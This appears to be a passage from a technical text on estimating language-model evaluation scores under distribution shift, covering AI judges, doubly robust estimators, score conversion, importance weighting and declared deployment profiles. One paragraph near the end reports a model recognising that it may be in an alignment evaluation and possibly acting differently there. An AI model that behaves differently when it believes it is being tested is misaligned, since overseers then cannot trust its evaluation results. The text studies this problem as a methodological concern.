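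Labelling a sample for the lung cancer model requires following people for six years, and until then the analyst has only the sensitivity analysis. Where outcomes arrive sooner, the number of labels worth collecting depends on the decision. Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, in *Value-of-information analysis for external validation of risk prediction models*, measure the expected loss from not knowing which of the available decisions is best in a new population. If a clinic would use the rash model at any accuracy above 60 percent and is confident that the odds of infection are between half and double those at the source clinic, more labels would not change its decision, because even the lowest accuracy in the table, 63.9 percent, is high enough. If it requires 75 percent, the ranges do not show whether the model is accurate enough, and 400 labels could settle the decision unless the accuracy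 turned out to be within a few points of 75 percent.

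## Language model scores carried over from tests to users' requests

A chatbot's developers can usually see what its users ask, but few users rate the answers. Developers therefore pay people to rate responses to a test set, or run the model on tasks with known solutions, and hope that the average score also holds for everyday use. Here X is the request and anything else recorded about it, such as earlier messages in the conversation. Y is a person's rating of the response, or whether the model completed the task. The source is the rated test set, and the target is a log of users' requests without ratings.

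Unlike researchers who must wait six years for cancer diagnoses, evaluators of language models can run the model on any logged request and see its response almost at once. Only the rating is missing, and a second language model, known as an AI judge, can rate every response cheaply. AI judges make systematic errors, such as favouring long answers, so evaluators still need some human ratings to correct for these errors.

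### Combining many AI ratings with a few human ones

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) estimate the average rating that people in a target population would give. Their X covers the request and the response, and also the rater's characteristics, such as age and education, because people can disagree about the same response. The AI judge reads a description of each rater and produces the rating that such a person might give. Some ratings are missing because raters drop out or fail attention checks. R again equals 1 if a rating is on record, and π(x) is the probability of this in the source.

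They make five assumptions. Four are nearly the same as Ulichney and Coston's for intensive care patients. Conditional independence here means that the same kind of rater gives the same content the same distribution of ratings in both domains. These four assumptions lead to the same two-weight formula, which does not use the AI rating. The fifth is that the AI rating depends only on X and random noise. It therefore adds no information about Y beyond X, so it cannot make up for a failure of conditional independence. The AI rating helps only with estimation, because a few hundred human ratings are too few to show how those ratings depend on every feature of a text but may be enough to show how they depend on an AI judge's score.

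The estimator has the doubly robust form from the lung cancer example. With J for the AI rating, it is

(1/n₀) × sum over target cases of μ̂(X, J) + (1/n₁) × sum over rated source cases of α̂(X) [Y − μ̂(X, J)],

where μ̂ predicts the human rating and α̂ estimates w/π.

Suppose that half of a chatbot's users ask medical questions, compared with a fifth of the test set.

| | Everyday questions | Medical questions |
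|---|---|---|
| Share of test set | 80% | 20% |
| Share of users' requests | 50% | 50% |
| Raters who finish | 90% | 60% |
| Helpful, according to people | 80% | 50% |
| Helpful, according to the AI judge | 85% | 75% |

People would rate 65 percent of the responses to users as helpful. Four methods give these estimates when they use the AI rating itself as the prediction.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
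| AI ratings of users' requests | 80.0% |
| Human ratings of the test set | 75.7% |
| AI ratings, minus the average gap between AI and human ratings | 72.1% |
| AI ratings, minus the weighted average gap | 65.0% |

The third method is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which usually assumes that the rated and unrated cases come from the same distribution. It corrects too little here because the judge's scores are most inflated on medical questions, which are rare in the test set and which raters often skip.

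When X is text, estimating w and π separately and dividing one by the other can produce wild weights. Guerdan and colleagues instead search for the function β that minimises

E_P[R β(X)²] − 2 E_Q[β(X)].

At each x, this means minimising p(x)π(x)β² − 2q(x)β, where p and q are the source and target densities. The minimum is at β = q(x) / (p(x)π(x)) = w(x)/π(x). A model can therefore learn the combined weight in one step, without dividing by an estimated probability.

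### Tests with partly simulated raters

Guerdan and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial data and on two collections of real conversations, DICES and PRISM. From DICES, they used 300 conversations, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Safety experts had identified one kind of harm in the source conversations and several in the target conversations. From PRISM, they used 1,000 conversations, with GPT-5 instead of people rating their helpfulness from 1 to 100. The source users had been asked to discuss controversial topics, while the target users could discuss anything.

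The researchers varied the size of the shift, the share of missing ratings and the quality of the AI ratings. The table shows averages over these conditions. Coverage is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true target average.

| Method | PRISM error, in points | PRISM coverage | DICES error, in points | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings of the source | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
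| AI ratings of the target | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| RePPI, a form of prediction-powered inference | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust, w and π estimated separately | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, combined weight | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The last method was the most accurate on both, although its intervals for DICES were still too narrow. Weighting alone did much worse than no correction. A likely reason is that the formula doesn't force the estimated weights to average 1. If they average 0.7, the estimated rating is about 30 percent too low.

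The AI ratings in most of these tests were human ratings with noise and bias added, so they contained information about individual human ratings that a judge who sees only X could not have. This violates the fifth assumption. The researchers also tried real AI judges on DICES. GPT-5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.43, and GPT-4o mini's at 0.23. The doubly robust intervals still had higher coverage than RePPI's with every judge.

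The tests provide less evidence about conditional independence. One model produced all the PRISM ratings, so source and target raters could not apply different standards. The researchers also converted each exchange into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and reduced it to 15 numbers, which the estimator used instead of the full text. Conditional independence then has to hold given those 15 numbers, and it can fail given them even if it holds given the full text, as with the learned representations discussed earlier.

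### When the judge's score replaces the response

A common shortcut is to drop the response from X and keep only the judge's score J. The evaluator uses a small human-rated sample to learn the average human rating for each score, and then converts the scores of all the other responses. This makes J a surrogate outcome, a cheap measurement that stands in for a costly one. The formula is

E_Q[Y] = E_Q[ E_P(Y given J) ],

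and it requires responses with the same score to have the same average human rating in both domains.

For example, suppose a judge gives 8 out of 10 both to careful responses, which people rate 80 on average, and to merely long ones, which people rate 40. If 80 percent of the source responses that score 8 are careful, an 8 corresponds to an average human rating of 72. If only 30 percent of a new system's responses that score 8 are careful, an 8 corresponds to 52. The requests can be identical, because the shift comes from how the system writes.

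Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a test for this kind of failure. Let f be the conversion learned from the source. The error in the converted average is exactly

E_Q[Y] − E_Q[f(J)] = E_Q[Y − f(J)],

so the evaluator collects about 50 to 200 trusted ratings of the new system's responses and checks whether the average gap between rating and conversion differs from zero. If it does, the evaluator learns a new conversion for that system or declines to report a score.

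They tried this with 4,961 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of anonymous language models. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted ratings in place of people. They learned the conversion from responses by Llama 3.3 70B. It passed the test for a second run of the same model, for the same model with different instructions, and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system told to give confusing, low-quality answers, overestimating their quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of the reason may be that Llama's ordinary responses probably included few this bad, and the conversion gives the same value to every score below the lowest it was learned from.

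In a separate experiment on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini judged its own code, and the converted scores were 0.065 too high. A judge's bias can therefore depend on which system it judges, even on the same tasks.

A small sample reveals only large errors. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 100 gaps has a standard error of 0.02. The test would almost always detect an error of 0.31, but it would miss an error of 0.03 about two times in three. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that errors for different kinds of requests can also cancel in the average, and they suggest checking the gap separately within ranges of the score.

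### Converting scores or correcting error rates

Evaluators can instead treat the judge as a diagnostic test with fixed error rates and use the same correction as for causes of death. Lee and colleagues adapted this correction to AI judges in 2025. Landesberg and Narayan tested it against score conversion on nearly 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, using each method to estimate how often the first of two responses was preferred.

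When the labelled sample had the same mix of outcomes as the test data, the conversion had a typical error of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the error-rate correction. The conversion uses the whole score, while the correction uses only whether the score is above or below a cut-off. The researchers then changed the labelled sample so that the first response won 30 percent of the time instead of about 51. The conversion's estimate was then 14 points too low, while the correction's average error stayed below 1 point.

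The conversion assumes covariate shift, where the distribution of Y given J stays the same, and the correction assumes label shift, where the distribution of J given Y stays the same. The experiment changed only the mix of outcomes, which guarantees label shift, so it doesn't show which assumption holds more often in real systems.

### A check against real preferences

The judge's scores can also be used to train another model to predict which of two responses a person will prefer. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* presents a method for estimating how well such a model will predict human preferences at a later date. The method uses three non-overlapping samples: a source with human labels, a larger source with AI labels, and an unlabelled target. Each source has its own density ratio because each may differ from the target in a different way.

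In the Chatbot Arena trial, the researchers used 2,816 early comparisons with human preferences and 3,590 later ones labeled by a panel of six AI models. The target was 1,499 comparisons from the end of the period, with the users' preferences withheld. The method estimated an AUC of 0.848 in the target, with a 95 percent interval from 0.814 to 0.881. The AUC calculated from the users' actual preferences was about 0.81, just below the interval. Two simpler versions of the method, with one or both corrections removed, gave estimates of about 0.825 and 0.797, both closer to 0.81.

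The comparison is slightly unfair to the full method, which estimates the AUC of a model trained on unlimited AI labels. The check used models trained on a few thousand labels, which would probably do slightly worse. In a second trial, which used AI predictions of people's incomes, the full method's estimate was 0.866, compared with 0.855 from the revealed outcomes. The simpler versions gave 0.838 and 0.707. The two trials suggest that the full method's estimates are close to the true values, but they don't establish that its intervals are reliable.

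### Why text strains overlap

A long text combines many word choices, and differences in each choice multiply, as they did for 20 yes-or-no covariates. Suppose two systems differ slightly in how they choose each word, so that E_P[w²] is 1.05 per word, and the words are independent. For a 200-word response, E_P[w²] is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so it would take about 17,000 logged responses from one system to provide as much information as a single response from the other.

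Landesberg and Narayan ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate the other systems by weighting Llama's logged responses. In the table, a response is typical of a system if it falls in a range that contains 90 percent of that system's own responses.

| System to evaluate | Effective sample size | After smoothing the weights | Logged responses typical of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, second run | 26% | 99% | 80% |
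| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful system | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

The second run fell short of the 100 percent effective sample size it should have had, so the calculated probabilities were themselves unreliable. Smoothing made the weights nearly equal and the effective sample sizes look adequate, but it could not supply the missing kinds of response. With smoothed weights, the method ranked pairs of systems correctly 47 percent of the time, no better than chance. Running each system on the requests and converting a judge's scores ranked them correctly 94 percent of the time. Evaluators can therefore avoid much of the overlap problem by generating new responses, although the source still has to cover the judge scores that the new system receives.

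The requests themselves can't be replaced in this way. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) weight requests from one coding benchmark to predict a model's score on another. They explicitly assume absolute continuity. They embed each request, fit a neural network to the distribution of embeddings in each benchmark, and weight each request by the ratio of the two fitted densities. They cap the weights at their 90th percentile to limit extreme values.

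One study used weighting to predict scores in both directions between BigCodeBench, which has 1,140 problems, and a set of 992 problems from HumanEval and EvoEval. The average error for four CodeLlama models was 1.1 percentage points. This is limited evidence for the method, because the score mostly measured how closely the code resembled a reference solution and the two benchmarks were about equally hard. Three of the simpler methods tested, including linear regression, had errors of equal size and opposite sign in the two directions, as would happen if they simply returned the source average. Their average error was only 1.7 points, so weighting seems to have removed about 0.6 points of error.

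Shi and colleagues tested the method on the share of problems solved at the first attempt only for the smallest model, and the errors were about 2 points. When they cut both benchmarks to 100 problems, some errors in the resemblance score exceeded 10 points, and the largest was 17. They note that overlap is hard to achieve across programming languages or very different kinds of task. The method also assumes that both benchmarks would score the same answer the same way, but one may have stricter tests.

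### How much users' requests vary

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) measured real differences between requests in WildChat, a collection of a million requests to OpenAI's models. They trained 81 models on requests from particular periods, user groups or regions. They then used GPT-4o to compare each with a model trained on requests like those in the test. MAUVE is a similarity score that is close to 1 for samples from the same distribution.

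| Training and test requests differ in | MAUVE | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random samples) | 0.96 | – | – |
| Month | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Similarity between requests predicted the losses poorly. Requests from different user groups were slightly more alike than requests from different months, yet the models lost far more often across groups than across months. One reason is that both models in the comparisons across months had trained on the earlier months. Some heavy users also send the same template repeatedly, so training on their requests may have included near-copies of the test requests.

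The loss rates show that it matters which requests a model learns from, but not how far its average rating would fall, because a model can lose nearly every comparison by a small margin. Overlap can hold even when similarity is low, since the source only has to cover the target. But later requests tended to be longer and contain more detailed instructions, and an older test set may include nothing like them.

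Long conversations add another difficulty because what a user writes after the first message depends on how the system replied. The target distribution therefore changes with the model, and a log of conversations with an old model doesn't show what users would have written to a new one. Guerdan and colleagues used single exchanges taken from longer dialogues. Landesberg and Narayan used only first messages, as did Seegmiller and Preum.

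### When the same request gets a different rating

Conditional independence can fail when someone other than the user rates the answer. A paid rater and a patient may have the same age and education, but only the patient knows whether the advice suited their condition. Guerdan and colleagues' covariates include age and education but not what the person needed from the answer.

It can also fail because X omits some context. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) tested language models on seven economic games and choices, such as dividing money with a stranger. They kept the payoffs the same and changed only the wording and setting. For each game, they used some settings to fit a formula that predicts the model's choice from the payoffs, then tested the formula in another setting. It often predicted worse than a formula fitted in the new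 setting. Asking the models to reason step by step helped on average but not always, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the others.

In this experiment, Y is the model's choice and X contains only the payoffs, so Y depends on the setting even when X is the same. Adding the full wording to X would solve this problem in principle, but hardly any two requests have identical wording, so the analyst would again have too little overlap. An evaluator who sorts loan applications by income and credit history faces the same trade-off, because a model may also respond to the applicant's tone.

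If a model recognises a test and acts differently, its responses, and so Y, depend on S even when the recorded X is the same. Patients and customers' loan records do not create this violation. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. The model may not have changed its behaviour as a result, but the test scores alone cannot rule out that it did. Weighting would not help. If the analyst added to X whatever had revealed the test, overlap would fail instead, because real requests would have no matching test cases.

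### Whose requests should count?

One objection to weighting test scores to match users' requests is that a general-purpose assistant has no defensible target distribution. People use it for tasks that its developers never foresaw, and they change what they ask as they learn what it can do. Dong and colleagues compare handing decisions to such a system to signing an incomplete contract, because nobody can list every case in advance. Last month's log of requests is a real distribution, but the WildChat results suggest that it soon becomes out of date. On this view, weighting a score to match the log gives a precise estimate of performance on a mix of requests that no longer matters.

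An evaluator can specify a mix of requests and report a model's score for that mix. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the mathematics. Let Z be a recorded characteristic of each test question, such as its subject or difficulty. The evaluator chooses a deployment distribution Q_Z that is absolutely continuous with respect to the benchmark's distribution P_Z, and weights each question by the ratio of Q_Z to P_Z at its value of Z. For example, if a model answers 90 percent of coding questions and 60 percent of medical questions correctly, its score for an equal mix of the two is 75 percent.

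| Declared profile | Score |
|---|---|
| 80% coding, 20% medical | 84% |
| 50% coding, 50% medical | 75% |
| 20% coding, 80% medical | 66% |

If an evaluator publishes the score for each subject, any user can calculate the score for their own mix of subjects. Even someone who doesn't know the mix knows that the score lies between 60 and 90 percent, provided that these are the only two subjects.

Zhang and colleagues also use AI ratings to make the weighted score more precise. They take the average AI rating of the graded questions minus the average for all the questions, multiply this difference by a coefficient, and subtract the result from the score. When both averages use the same weights as the score, the difference is zero on average in large samples, so bias in the AI ratings does not bias the score. If people grade a share π of the questions and the AI ratings explain a share R² of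 the variance, the variance falls by a factor of 1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²). With π = 0.1 and R² = 0.6, the factor is about 2.2. They prove this result for weighted scores but tested only a related method, which estimates how accuracy varies with a characteristic such as difficulty. On eight benchmarks, that method's mean squared error was about 5.5 times lower than that of human grades alone.

Declaring a profile makes clear what the score refers to, which answers the objection well when the intended use is narrow, such as a company's customer service. This answer is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because the profile can include only subjects that the benchmark covers. Zhang and colleagues also define the target by assuming conditional independence, meaning that questions with the same Z have the same distribution of results in both domains. The weighted figure is therefore the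 score on benchmark questions mixed in the declared proportions. If the benchmark's medical questions come from exams and users' questions leave out important symptoms, the model could do much worse with users even when the declared proportions are right.
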